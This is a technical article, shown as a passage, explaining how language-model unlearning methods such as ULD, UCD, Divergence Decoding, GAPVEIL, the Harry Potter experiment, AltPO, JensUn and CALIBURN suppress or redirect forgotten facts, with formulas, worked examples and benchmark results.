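| Porto | 4 | 0 | 4 | 62.4% |
| the | 3 | 0 | 3 | 23.0% |
| Madrid | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8.4% |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.1% |

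The result is close to an outright ban, and the false answer "Porto" is again the most likely. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the value used in the TOFU experiments, "Lisbon" would keep 10.1%. Subtraction can also promote tokens by accident. If the assistant gave a nonsensical token a logit of −8, the correction would raise that token's logit by 8. ULD includes a filter to prevent such errors.

The assistant consists of the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers, followed by the main model's output matrix. These weights stay frozen, and training adjusts fewer than 20 million added parameters. This made training more than three times faster than with NPO.

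ULD's results were strong for 2024. Its forget quality on TOFU was 0.73 on the 5% split and 0.48 on the 10% split, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The overall utility score stayed at 0.62 after unlearning, even though overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9 on the 10% split.

The method also depended on extra training data written by GPT-3.5, which included paraphrases of the forgotten answers and deliberately false answers. The assistant had to produce a uniform distribution on the false answers so that it would learn only the true ones. Without the extra data, forget quality on the 10% split fell from 0.52 to 10⁻⁷.

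### UCD and the condition for exact recovery

A single assistant may give a token a high logit because it is common in ordinary language, and not because of anything in the forget set. Comparing two assistants helps to cancel out what they have in common. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, start with a small model that has never seen the forget set. They fine-tune one copy of it on the forget set and another on the retain set. If these copies assign probabilities $a^{f}$ and $a^{r}$, the correction is

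$$\log p' = \log p - \alpha\,(\log a^{f} - \log a^{r})$$

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. When both copies give "in" a high probability after "born", the difference is near zero and the main model's prediction stands. "Lisbon" after "Mara Velin was born in" should be much more likely under the first copy, so its probability falls.

Under one condition, this recovers the retrained model exactly. Let $p^*$ be the retrained model's distribution, and suppose that for every token

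$$\log a^{f} - \log a^{r} = m\,(\log p - \log p^*)$$

with the same positive number $m$. Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then gives

$$\log p' = \log p - (\log p - \log p^*) = \log p^*$$

The assumption is that the differences between the small models' logits are proportional to those between the large models' logits. The differences may be larger or smaller, but their pattern across tokens has to be the same. To use one $\alpha$ for every prompt, the developer also needs $m$ to be the same for every prompt. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that strict proportionality may be too much to expect in practice, and they have no rigorous guarantee beyond this simple case.

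If $m$ varies, no single $\alpha$ is right for every token, so some tokens remain too likely and others become too unlikely. Suppose that retraining would lower the logit of "Lisbon" from 6 to 3, which gives it a probability of 19.2%. If the small models differ by only 1.5 on this token, the right strength is $\alpha = 2$, and $\alpha = 1$ would leave "Lisbon" at 51.5%. If the large models have the same logits for another forgotten fact but the small models differ by 3, the right strength is $\alpha = 1$, and $\alpha = 2$ would lower the answer's probability to 1.2%. If the small model failed to learn a fact, the difference is zero and no value of $\alpha$ will suppress the answer.

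UCD nevertheless came close to the retrained model on the news articles in MUSE. These tests used Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters in the main model and 7 billion in each auxiliary model. The best values are those closest to the retrained model's.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
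| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |

UCD sometimes even made the same errors as the retrained model. Asked in TOFU for the name of an author born in Baku, both gave the false name Leyla Qasimova.

However, Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ and reported the best. On the news articles, $\alpha = 1$ gave the privacy score of 9.6 above, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gave −99.9, a sign of far too little unlearning. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would find it hard to choose $\alpha$.

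The method also needs a small model that was never trained on the text to be forgotten. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter books in MUSE because they could not obtain such a version of Llama 2. In place of such a model, they tried one that had already undergone unlearning with NPO. They report that this improves on NPO alone, but their figures for the news articles don't clearly support that. The score on retained articles fell from 34.3 to 28.1, and the score on forgotten articles fell from 28.8 to 25.5, further below the retrained model's 38.1.

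### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same kind of correction with a change to the training. In TOFU's 10% split, the retain set is about nine times larger than the forget set. Two auxiliaries trained on one set each would differ partly because one had seen much more data. Merchant and Levy therefore train one auxiliary on both sets and the other on the retain set alone, so that the forget set is the main difference between them. If $z^{p}$ are the logits of the first and $z^{q}$ those of the second, the linear version of the method is

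$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{q} - z^{p})$$

At each position, a second version bans the $k$ tokens whose logits exceed the clean auxiliary's by the most. In the benchmark tests, Merchant and Levy lowered the banned tokens' logits to the $k$-th largest value in the original distribution instead of minus infinity, because a probability of zero would have made the privacy scores meaningless.

They compared both versions with older methods on the 10% split of TOFU, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and auxiliary models with about 1 billion parameters. In the table, higher scores are better, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

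| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, ranked | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| δ-unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

ULD and δ-unlearning did much worse here than in their original tests, which used a different model and different tuning. The linear version of Divergence Decoding nearly matches the retrained model on every measure. The ranked version has a higher overall score because it gives the forgotten answers even less often than the retrained model, which never saw them. That doesn't make it better than retraining, and its privacy score is lower.

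The linear version also needs careful tuning. Its privacy score was 0.53 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.73 at $\alpha = 2$. On MUSE, Divergence Decoding was only slightly better than the strongest competing methods at suppressing answers to questions, and worse than some of them at preventing verbatim recall.

Merchant and Levy also replaced the neural auxiliaries with trigram models, which predict each token from counts of three-token sequences. These add almost no computation and worked well on some of the MUSE tests, mainly where the questions resembled the training text. They failed almost completely on TOFU, where the questions are more complex.

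### Vocabulary and running costs

All four methods add or subtract logits one vocabulary entry at a time, so each entry has to be the same token in every model. If the main model has a single token for "Lisbon" and the auxiliary splits it into "Lis" and "bon", the auxiliary has no "Lisbon" logit to subtract from the main model's. ULD avoids the problem by building its auxiliary from the main model. The others normally use smaller models from the same family.

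Merchant and Levy tried to relax this requirement by matching the text of tokens across vocabularies. With auxiliaries from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, results on MUSE stayed close to those with Llama auxiliaries. On TOFU, the best overall score was 0.59, lower than the 0.63 they measured for plain gradient ascent.

Running the auxiliaries also takes computing power. If the main model has $N$ parameters and each of two auxiliaries has $n$, they increase the computation per token by a fraction of roughly $2n/N$. Two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries therefore add about 20% to the computation of a 10-billion-parameter model, and the two 7-billion-parameter auxiliaries in the UCD tests add about 108% to that of the 13-billion-parameter main model. The delay for users can be much smaller, because the models can run at the same time on separate processors. Merchant and Levy measured a delay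 of less than 0.1% for most combinations.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that UCD needed less hardware than gradient ascent to prepare but more to run. For a 70-billion-parameter model, preparing UCD took two L40S graphics processors, while gradient ascent took eight of the much larger H200s. Running UCD then took four H200s, while running the model altered by gradient ascent took one.

To avoid the extra computation during generation, a developer can train the main model to imitate its own corrected outputs on the forget set. Merchant and Levy's version scored 0.73 on TOFU. By their formula, an 8-billion-parameter model with 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and ten passes over the forget set would have to process about 130 tokens in use for every token in the forget set before this training saved more computation than it used. But the correction then becomes a change to the weights, and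 a later section examines what such changes leave inside a model.

### What remains in the model

Without that extra training, the main model still holds the facts it was meant to forget, because these methods don't change its weights. Ren and colleagues therefore classify the methods as output suppression.

ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding also train another model on the forget set, and the developer has to keep that model for as long as the system runs. This is a drawback if the purpose was to honour a deletion request. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting UCD as permanent deletion.

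### Checking a finished draft with GAPVEIL

The corrections above act on each token before the model writes it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) introduced GAPVEIL, which checks a whole answer after it is written. It requires two full-sized models, the original and a version altered by an unlearning method such as NPO. The original writes the answers, and the altered version serves only as a reference for detecting forgotten content.

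For a question $x$ and a draft answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, GAPVEIL computes the average gap

$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

where each probability depends on the question and the preceding tokens of the draft. A large gap means that unlearning made the draft much less likely. The procedure has four steps:

1. The original model writes a draft.
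2. Both models score the draft, which gives $G$.
3. If $G$ is no higher than a set threshold, the system releases the draft.
4. Otherwise, the system bans the content tokens of the rejected draft, apart from those in the question, and the original model writes another.

Suppose the answer is one token long, the threshold is 3, and the unlearned reference gives "Lisbon" 0.2% and "Porto" 60%. The gap for "Lisbon" is $\log(0.826/0.002)$, or about 6.0, so the system rejects it. The gap for "Porto" is $\log(0.112/0.60)$, or about −1.7, so the system accepts this false answer.

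The bans in the fourth step save time by preventing the second draft from containing "Lisbon". Without them, the expected number of drafts is $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability that the original model gives to acceptable answers. If "Lisbon" is the only unacceptable answer, the expected number is about 5.8, but it would be 1,000 if the model gave "Lisbon" a probability of 99.9%.

Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap for this test to work. Tiwary and colleagues therefore add a training stage, GAPWIDEN, which raises the average gap on forget-set answers to at least 6 and keeps the gap on the retain set near zero. Averaging could still hide a secret in a long answer. If one token in a 20-token draft has a gap of 6 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.3.

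Tiwary and colleagues applied their procedure to eleven unlearning methods. On the 10% split of TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average retain score rose from 0.63 to 0.96 because the undamaged original model now wrote the answers. The forgetting score rose from 0.90 to 0.93. On the news articles in MUSE, the forgetting score rose from 0.58 to 0.89, but the retain score fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the forgotten and retained articles, which caused the system to reject correct answers about the retained ones.

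With GAPVEIL, the model that writes the answers keeps all the knowledge it was meant to forget, and the reference model adds a further risk. Tiwary and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to either model's weights could in theory use the widened gap to extract data that someone asked to have deleted. They assume the provider keeps both models confidential, and they advise against using the method as it stands for models with public weights.

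## Redirecting probability to a replacement answer

In the examples so far, suppressing "Lisbon" usually left the false answer "Porto" as the most likely token. Redirection methods specify the replacement, which can be a different answer, a refusal, or a flat distribution in which all tokens are equally likely. The table shows the target probabilities for training after "Mara Velin was born in", using the same five-token vocabulary.

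| Next token | Original | Different answer | Refusal | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 82.6% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Porto | 11.2% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| the | 4.1% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Madrid | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| a | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The refusal here is "a place I do not know", because "I don't know" would be ungrammatical after "born in".

### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent because it would damage the model's handling of ordinary phrases such as "my name is", and because lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would make "Hermione" the most likely answer. They wanted to train the model on generic predictions, their term for what a model that had not been trained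 on the books would predict.

They had no such model, but they could easily make its opposite. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them. This reinforced model tends to continue even a neutral sentence, such as "His best friends were", with characters from the books. A token whose logit rises during the extra training is therefore probably connected with Harry Potter. If $z$ are the original model's logits and $z^{r}$ the reinforced model's, the generic logits are

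$$z^{g} = z - \alpha \max(0,\; z^{r} - z)$$

with $\alpha = 5$ in the experiment. In the Mara Velin example, suppose that further training on her biography raises the logit of "Lisbon" from 6 to 7. The formula lowers it to $6 - 5 \times 1 = 1$, and "Porto" becomes the most likely token.

Because of the maximum, the formula subtracts only increases in a logit, so it doesn't accidentally promote tokens, which ULD needs a filter to avoid. Without the maximum, if the extra training lowered the logit of "the" from 3 to 2, the formula would raise it to 8 and make "the" the top prediction.

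The subtraction fails when the original model already gives an answer such a high probability that more training hardly raises it. If the logit of "Lisbon" rises only to 6.2, the formula lowers it to 5, and "Lisbon" remains the most likely answer. The subtraction can also fail when the reinforced model shifts probability from one forbidden name to another. If "Hermione" gains probability at the expense of "Ron", the formula lowers only the logit of "Hermione", so "Ron" becomes more likely.

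Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. They gave GPT-4 passages from the books and had it list the distinctive expressions with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and "Tom" for "Ron". After replacing these terms in the books, they ran the original model on the rewritten text and used its logits in place of $z$ in the formula. The token with the highest resulting logit became the training label at each position.

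Finally, they trained the model on the original text with the new labels. The input still contains "Harry Potter", but the label for the next word comes from a sentence about someone called Jon. This breaks the link between Harry's name and the facts about him. Simply renaming Harry inside the model would have left those facts attached to the new name.

The dictionary might replace "Mara Velin" with "Jane Miller". If the model then continued "Jane Miller was born in" with "London", training would teach it to write "London" after "Mara Velin was born in". If the replacement name were also Portuguese, the original model might still favour "Lisbon" in the rewritten sentence, but the subtraction would probably remove that preference.

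Training on the replacements would also teach the model to contradict itself. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", for example, the label for the second "Harry" would be "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated appearances of a term out of the loss and lowering the logits of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22.4% to 0.0%, while that of "the" had risen from 8.6% to 57.4%. The capitalised token "Magic" first rose from 4.2% to 6.2%, then also disappeared. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, with the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, falling from 0.577 to 0.557.

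Both parts of the method contributed. The subtraction alone had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it did more damage to general ability.

The altered model wrote fluent falsehoods, describing Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and saying that his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. But when given a definition of the books' insult for people with non-magical parents, it still supplied the correct word, "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for further leaks. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily gave facts about the books when questioned in Russian.

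Eldan and Russinovich also warned that the books' distinctive vocabulary may have made the task easier. A dictionary of unusual names is well suited to removing Hogwarts, but a chemistry textbook has fewer such names, and much of what it teaches is ideas.

### AltPO

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna et al., 2024) replaces whole answers, so it needs no dictionary. The method, AltPO, gives the model a question and its correct answer and asks it to write a plausible answer with different facts. For a question about where Mara Velin was born, the model might write "She was born in Porto" and "She was born in Madrid". Training then raises the probability of these alternatives relative to the true answer.

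The loss extends NPO. Let $r_f$ be NPO's ratio of current to original probability for the forgotten answer, and let $r_a$ be the same ratio for an alternative. Then

$$L_{\text{AltPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_f}{r_a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

plus ordinary training on the retain set. If $r_a$ stayed at 1, this would be the NPO loss. The loss falls when the true answer becomes less likely and also when the alternative becomes more likely, so the model learns what to write as well as what to avoid.

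Mekala and colleagues compared AltPO with other methods on the 10% split of TOFU, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers about forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question, without requiring them to be true.

| Method | Forget quality | Sensible answers about forgotten authors | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
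| NPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Preference training with refusals as the alternatives | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

NPO had good forget quality, although most of its answers were nonsensical or inconsistent with the question. NPO scores 0.52 for sensible answers in a second table of the same paper, so the size of the gap between NPO and AltPO is uncertain, but AltPO scores higher in both tables. AltPO's remaining errors were mostly small changes to people's names.

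Raising the probability of alternative answers was not enough by itself. When Mekala and colleagues removed the part of the loss that lowers the true answer's probability, forget quality fell to about $10^{-12}$. They consider a version of this test close to Eldan and Russinovich's approach, although it left out the reinforced model. A model can learn to write "Porto" and still rate "Lisbon" as much more plausible than other cities, which lowers forget quality.

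The number of alternatives per question also affects forget quality, which was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Mekala and colleagues wanted several alternatives partly to limit misinformation. A model trained only on "Porto" would repeat it confidently, while one trained on five cities should be less certain. They suggest that a filter could then withhold uncertain answers. But with five alternatives, the model still assigned its own answers an average probability of 0.78, compared with 0.99 before unlearning, so the filter would have to reject fairly confident answers.

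The model that writes the alternatives has learned the true answer, so the alternatives may contain part of it. To check for this, Mekala and colleagues generated alternatives with a base Llama 2 model that had not been trained on TOFU. Forget quality was almost the same, at 0.71.

### JensUn

A developer who doesn't want the model to write falsehoods can train it to refuse. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called JensUn. For every question in the forget set, JensUn repeats the words "No idea" and cuts the result to the length of the original answer. If "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon" takes six tokens, the target is "No idea No idea No idea". The target distribution at each position puts 100% of the probability on the required token.

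JensUn measures the gap between the model's distribution $P$ and the target $Q$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

If $x$ is the question and $s$ is the refusal target, the forget loss for that question is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \sum_t \text{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s_{<t}),\; \delta_{s_t}\big)$$

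where $s_{<t}$ is the part of the refusal before position $t$, and $\delta_{s_t}$ is the one-hot distribution on its next token. A second term uses the JSD to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

The choice of divergence affects how violently training begins. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the required token. Adding up the sizes of the derivatives with respect to all the logits gives $2(1 - q)$ for the forward KL divergence and

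$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

for the JSD. If "No" starts at a probability of 0.1%, the total push is about 2.0 with the KL divergence and 0.007 with the JSD. The retain term exerts no push at the start, because the model hasn't yet changed. A KL loss therefore makes large changes before the retain term can oppose them. The JSD push starts small and peaks at about 0.31, when $q$ is near 30%.

To test the method, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions whose answers the model should forget. The questions covered five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both with and without other answered questions in the prompt. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The win rate compares the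 altered model's responses to general instructions with the original model's, and 0.50 means equal quality.

| Method | Forgotten facts still recalled | Accuracy on retained facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| "No idea" target with KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues then trained the altered models on 200 unrelated questions and answers. Recall of the forgotten facts rose to 3% for JensUn and to 40% for the KL version. Training on the retained questions brought back 23% of the facts for JensUn, although unlearning for twice as long cut this to 3%.

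JensUn did less well on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, when used to make a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model forget ten of them. The model's accuracy on those ten people fell from 78.6% to 6.1% on questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank items. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with the benchmark's default settings, lowered these scores only to 74.8% and 89.1%.

### How refusals spread

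A model that learns to answer "No idea" about Salem may start to give the same answer about other witch trials. Singh and colleagues checked for this with 400 retained questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings. None of the 4,000 responses contained the exact phrase "No idea", but 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% repeated words from the refusal without making sense.

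The rate varied by subject, from 0.5% for questions about space missions and 0.9% for eruptions and earthquakes to 2.8% for subjects close to Salem and 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars. These 400 questions were also in the retain set, so the model had been trained to answer them, and the rate may be higher for neighbouring questions outside that set. On RWKU, where the retain set and the test covered different people, accuracy on related questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%, though that drop includes wrong answers as well as refusals.

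Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, explain the spread by the similarity between forgotten and retained questions. Raising the probability of a refusal after "Where was Mara Velin born?" also raises it after the same question about another author. Ordinary training on the retain set reinforces the correct answers but does nothing directly to lower the refusals. Yuan and colleagues add a loss that does both. For a retained question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a refusal $s$, it is

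$$L_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(s \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The answer preservation loss is close to zero while the correct answer is much more likely than the refusal, and its gradient grows as the refusal's probability approaches that of the correct answer.

### Maximum entropy

Yuan and colleagues also propose a target that contains neither a false answer nor a refusal. They train the model towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary at every position in the forget set. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the uniform distribution has the highest possible value. If $H(P)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the loss at each position is

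$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, U) = \log |V| - H(P)$$

which reaches its minimum of zero when all tokens are equally likely. Like Unilogit, the method takes an untrained model as its guide. Yuan and colleagues prefer this standard partly because retrained models often invent answers themselves.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the target probability of "Lisbon" is 0.0008%, as in Unilogit, but here "Porto", "the" and every punctuation mark get the same value. A model that reached this target would produce random tokens. A model that came close might still leak the answer, because a program that always picks the most probable token would write "Lisbon" if it remained even slightly more probable than any other token.

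Yuan and colleagues compared the approaches by making Llama 3 8B Instruct forget 20 real people. The table's forgetting score is one minus the average of five measures of how well the model still gives the original answers. The score for neighbouring people combines six measures so that a single value near zero pulls the whole score to zero. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

| Method | Forgetting | Neighbouring people | TriviaQA |
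|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Refusals with a retain term | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Refusals with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Maximum entropy with a retain term | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Maximum entropy caused the most forgetting and the least damage to general knowledge, while answer preservation scored best on neighbouring people. But the forgetting score doesn't measure whether the answers about forgotten people are readable.

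*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach and lowers the entropy on the forget set, because a user may ask the same question many times and a spread-out distribution may eventually produce the forgotten answer. The risk depends on how many tokens share the probability. If "Lisbon" is one of five equally likely tokens, the probability that it appears at least once in ten attempts is 89%, compared with about 0.008% if it is one of 128,000. The number of tokens therefore matters for methods that flatten only the most likely tokens at selected positions, as *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) do to save computation.

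### Readable answers and true answers

A substitute answer usually reads best because it has the same form as the original, but it is deliberately false. Ren and colleagues describe such answers as natural but misleading, and note that they help hide that unlearning took place. A refusal has the opposite drawback of revealing the unlearning. If the model answers questions about every other author, "No idea" about Mara Velin suggests that someone had her data removed.

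Yuan and colleagues consider the false answers a legal risk. People may believe and repeat them, and the person concerned may then have to reveal the truth to correct them. If a chatbot tells everyone that Mara Velin comes from Porto, she can deny it, but people are then likely to ask where she does come from. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether a model should refuse to answer or behave like a retrained model that may invent an answer.

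For personal data, a refusal seems better in most cases because it avoids spreading a falsehood about a real person. This argument is weaker for a novel, where inventing a friend for Harry Potter does little harm. A flat distribution avoids making a specific false claim, but it doesn't produce a readable answer, so a deployed system would need another step to turn its output into a refusal. JensUn has a milder form of this problem because its target repeats "No idea" several times. Singh and colleagues suggest filtering the output into a more coherent refusal.

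### Refusing in mid-sentence

JensUn trains the model to write "No" straight after the question and "idea" after "No". Its forget loss never uses the prefix "Mara Velin was born in". If the model reaches that prefix, perhaps because the user supplied the opening words of the answer, training has not directly changed which word it predicts next.

After "Marie Curie was born in", grammar makes a refusal unlikely. If "I" has a probability of one in a million at that point, its logit would have to rise by about 13.6 to match that of "Lisbon", which could easily produce "Marie Curie was born in I don't know". The token "a" fits the grammar and its logit would have to rise by only 5, but it can begin "a suburb of Lisbon" as well as "a place I do not know".

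After ordinary refusal training, Yuan and colleagues' model refused most of the questions it was meant to keep answering. Yet the average probability of the tokens in the correct answers, each measured after the correct preceding tokens, hardly changed. A likely explanation is that training had changed the first word of the response but left the rest of the old answer intact.

Singh and colleagues added the first few tokens of the correct answer to the question as a hint, and the model unlearned with JensUn still gave none of the 100 facts. But because the hint was part of the question, the model could still begin its response with a refusal, which makes this an easier case than one where the response has already begun.

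The other methods do train at the position after "was born in". Eldan and Russinovich put a new label there, AltPO's alternative answers can contain the same opening words, and maximum entropy flattens the predicted distribution at every position in the text. With a fixed refusal, the system has to refuse at the first token or discard the unfinished sentence and start again.

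## Choosing which token positions to change

Only about a quarter of the tokens in TOFU's forget answers carry the facts a model should forget. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* puts the average share at 25.5% on the 1% split and 28.2% on the 10% split. Some answers contain nothing sensitive. For example, the answer to be forgotten for a question about which authors influenced the fictitious Moshe Ben-David is that there is no definitive information. Training against that answer mostly teaches the model to avoid a normal way of admitting ignorance.

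### Every token or only some

A method that lowers the logit of every token in "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon" also damages the model's ordinary grammar. Retained answers about other authors also use "was born in", and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* warns that unlearning such shared language can lower performance on the retain set.

In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) assume that training on a token that carries the fact helps remove the fact (signal), while training on any other token only disturbs other abilities (noise). If $k$ of an answer's $T$ tokens carry the fact, training on those alone improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of roughly $T/k$, which is five for four tokens out of 20. The assumption is optimistic, since training against "Lisbon" could also disturb what the model knows about Portugal.

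Leaving tokens out is also risky, because they can reveal the answer. Suppose the forget set contains "Mara Velin was born in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal". If training changes the logits only at "Lisbon", the model may write "Porto, the capital of Portugal", which is false but still identifies Lisbon.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that correct labels for every token substantially improve the balance between forgetting and retention. Such labels are hard to obtain, so most methods use a signal that is easier to get. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), for example, compares the scores of two assistant models trained on different parts of the data.

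### How NPO and CALIBURN treat the pieces of a name

A method that trains on every token may still suppress some much more than others. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. They then measured the probability of individual tokens in answers about the books, given the correct preceding tokens. The table shows the change relative to the original probability for some of these tokens, which they sorted by hand into sensitive and ordinary ones.

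| Token | Original probability | Change after NPO | Change after CALIBURN |
|---|---|---|---|
| oldemort (Voldemort) | 99.6% | −100% | −96.3% |
| Snape | 99.8% | −0.6% | −90.1% |
| McG (McGonagall) | 99.8% | +0.1% | −48.4% |
| erva (Minerva) | 99.98% | −0.01% | −30.0% |
| phoenix | 67.1% | +10.0% | −62.0% |
| Az (Azkaban) | 98.8% | −51.0% | −15.7% |
| the (ordinary) | 57.8% | −37.6% | −15.8% |
| We (ordinary) | 99.8% | +0.1% | −8.1% |

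Tokenizers split rare words into fragments such as "oldemort", each with its own logit. NPO almost eliminated "oldemort", left "McG" and "erva" unchanged, and made "phoenix" more likely. It also suppressed the ordinary word "the" more than "Snape".

A likely reason is that NPO calculates a single weight for the whole text. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier calculation, that weight falls to 0.02 once 20 tokens have become ten times less likely and the rest are unchanged. When Yang and colleagues trained on the full text of the books, each passage had 2,048 tokens. After that point, training would barely lower the probability of the other 2,028, including any names among them. Yang and colleagues didn't track these tokens during training, so this is an inference from the formula.

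CALIBURN gives each token a separate weight based on its current probability $p_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\beta\, p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta} + (1-p_i)^{\beta}}$$

It then averages the weighted updates over the length of the text. With $\beta = 2$, the weight is 1.98 for a token with a probability of 90%, 1 at 50% and 0.02 at 10%. Training can therefore put less weight on "oldemort" once that token has become unlikely, while continuing to lower the probability of "McG".

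CALIBURN lowered the probability of all 14 sensitive tokens that Yang and colleagues list, but not always by enough. "McG" still had a probability of 51% and "erva" 70%. A token above 50% is always the model's top prediction, and at least six of the 14 tokens were still the top prediction after CALIBURN, compared with at least ten after NPO.

The weights alone don't explain why CALIBURN mostly spared ordinary words. "Snape" and "We" started at almost the same probability, so the formula would give them nearly the same weight, yet the probability of "Snape" fell by 90% and that of "We" by 8%. Perhaps ordinary words are harder to suppress because so much of a model's training supports them.

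Separate weights made a large difference in a test that used 132 questions and answers about the Harry Potter books. CALIBURN lowered the score for knowledge of Harry Potter from 40.0 to 0.7, while a version with one loss per answer lowered it only to 35.0. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.5% to 59.1% with CALIBURN and to 60.3% with the other version. When trained on the full books instead, CALIBURN lowered the Harry Potter score to 2.3, but MMLU accuracy fell to 52.2%. On TOFU, with the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5, CALIBURN passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 on the 1% split and failed on the two larger ones.

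### TokenUnlearn

CALIBURN measures how likely a token is and makes no attempt to judge whether it carries the fact. Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, tries to find the tokens that do. It hides the nouns in the question and measures how far the probability of each answer token shifts. If $x$ is the question, $\tilde{x}$ the question with its nouns masked, and $y_i$ the answer token at position $i$, the score is

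$$\Delta_i = \left| \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<i}) \right|$$

The assumption is that a token carries the fact if its probability depends on what the question is about. Wu and Zhou combine this score with the entropy $H_i$ of the model's prediction, to catch positions where the model hesitates between several plausible facts. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they compute

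$$\phi_i = 0.7\,\bar{\Delta}_i + 0.3\,\bar{H}_i$$

and apply the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens. A softer version trains on every token but gives more weight to those with high scores.

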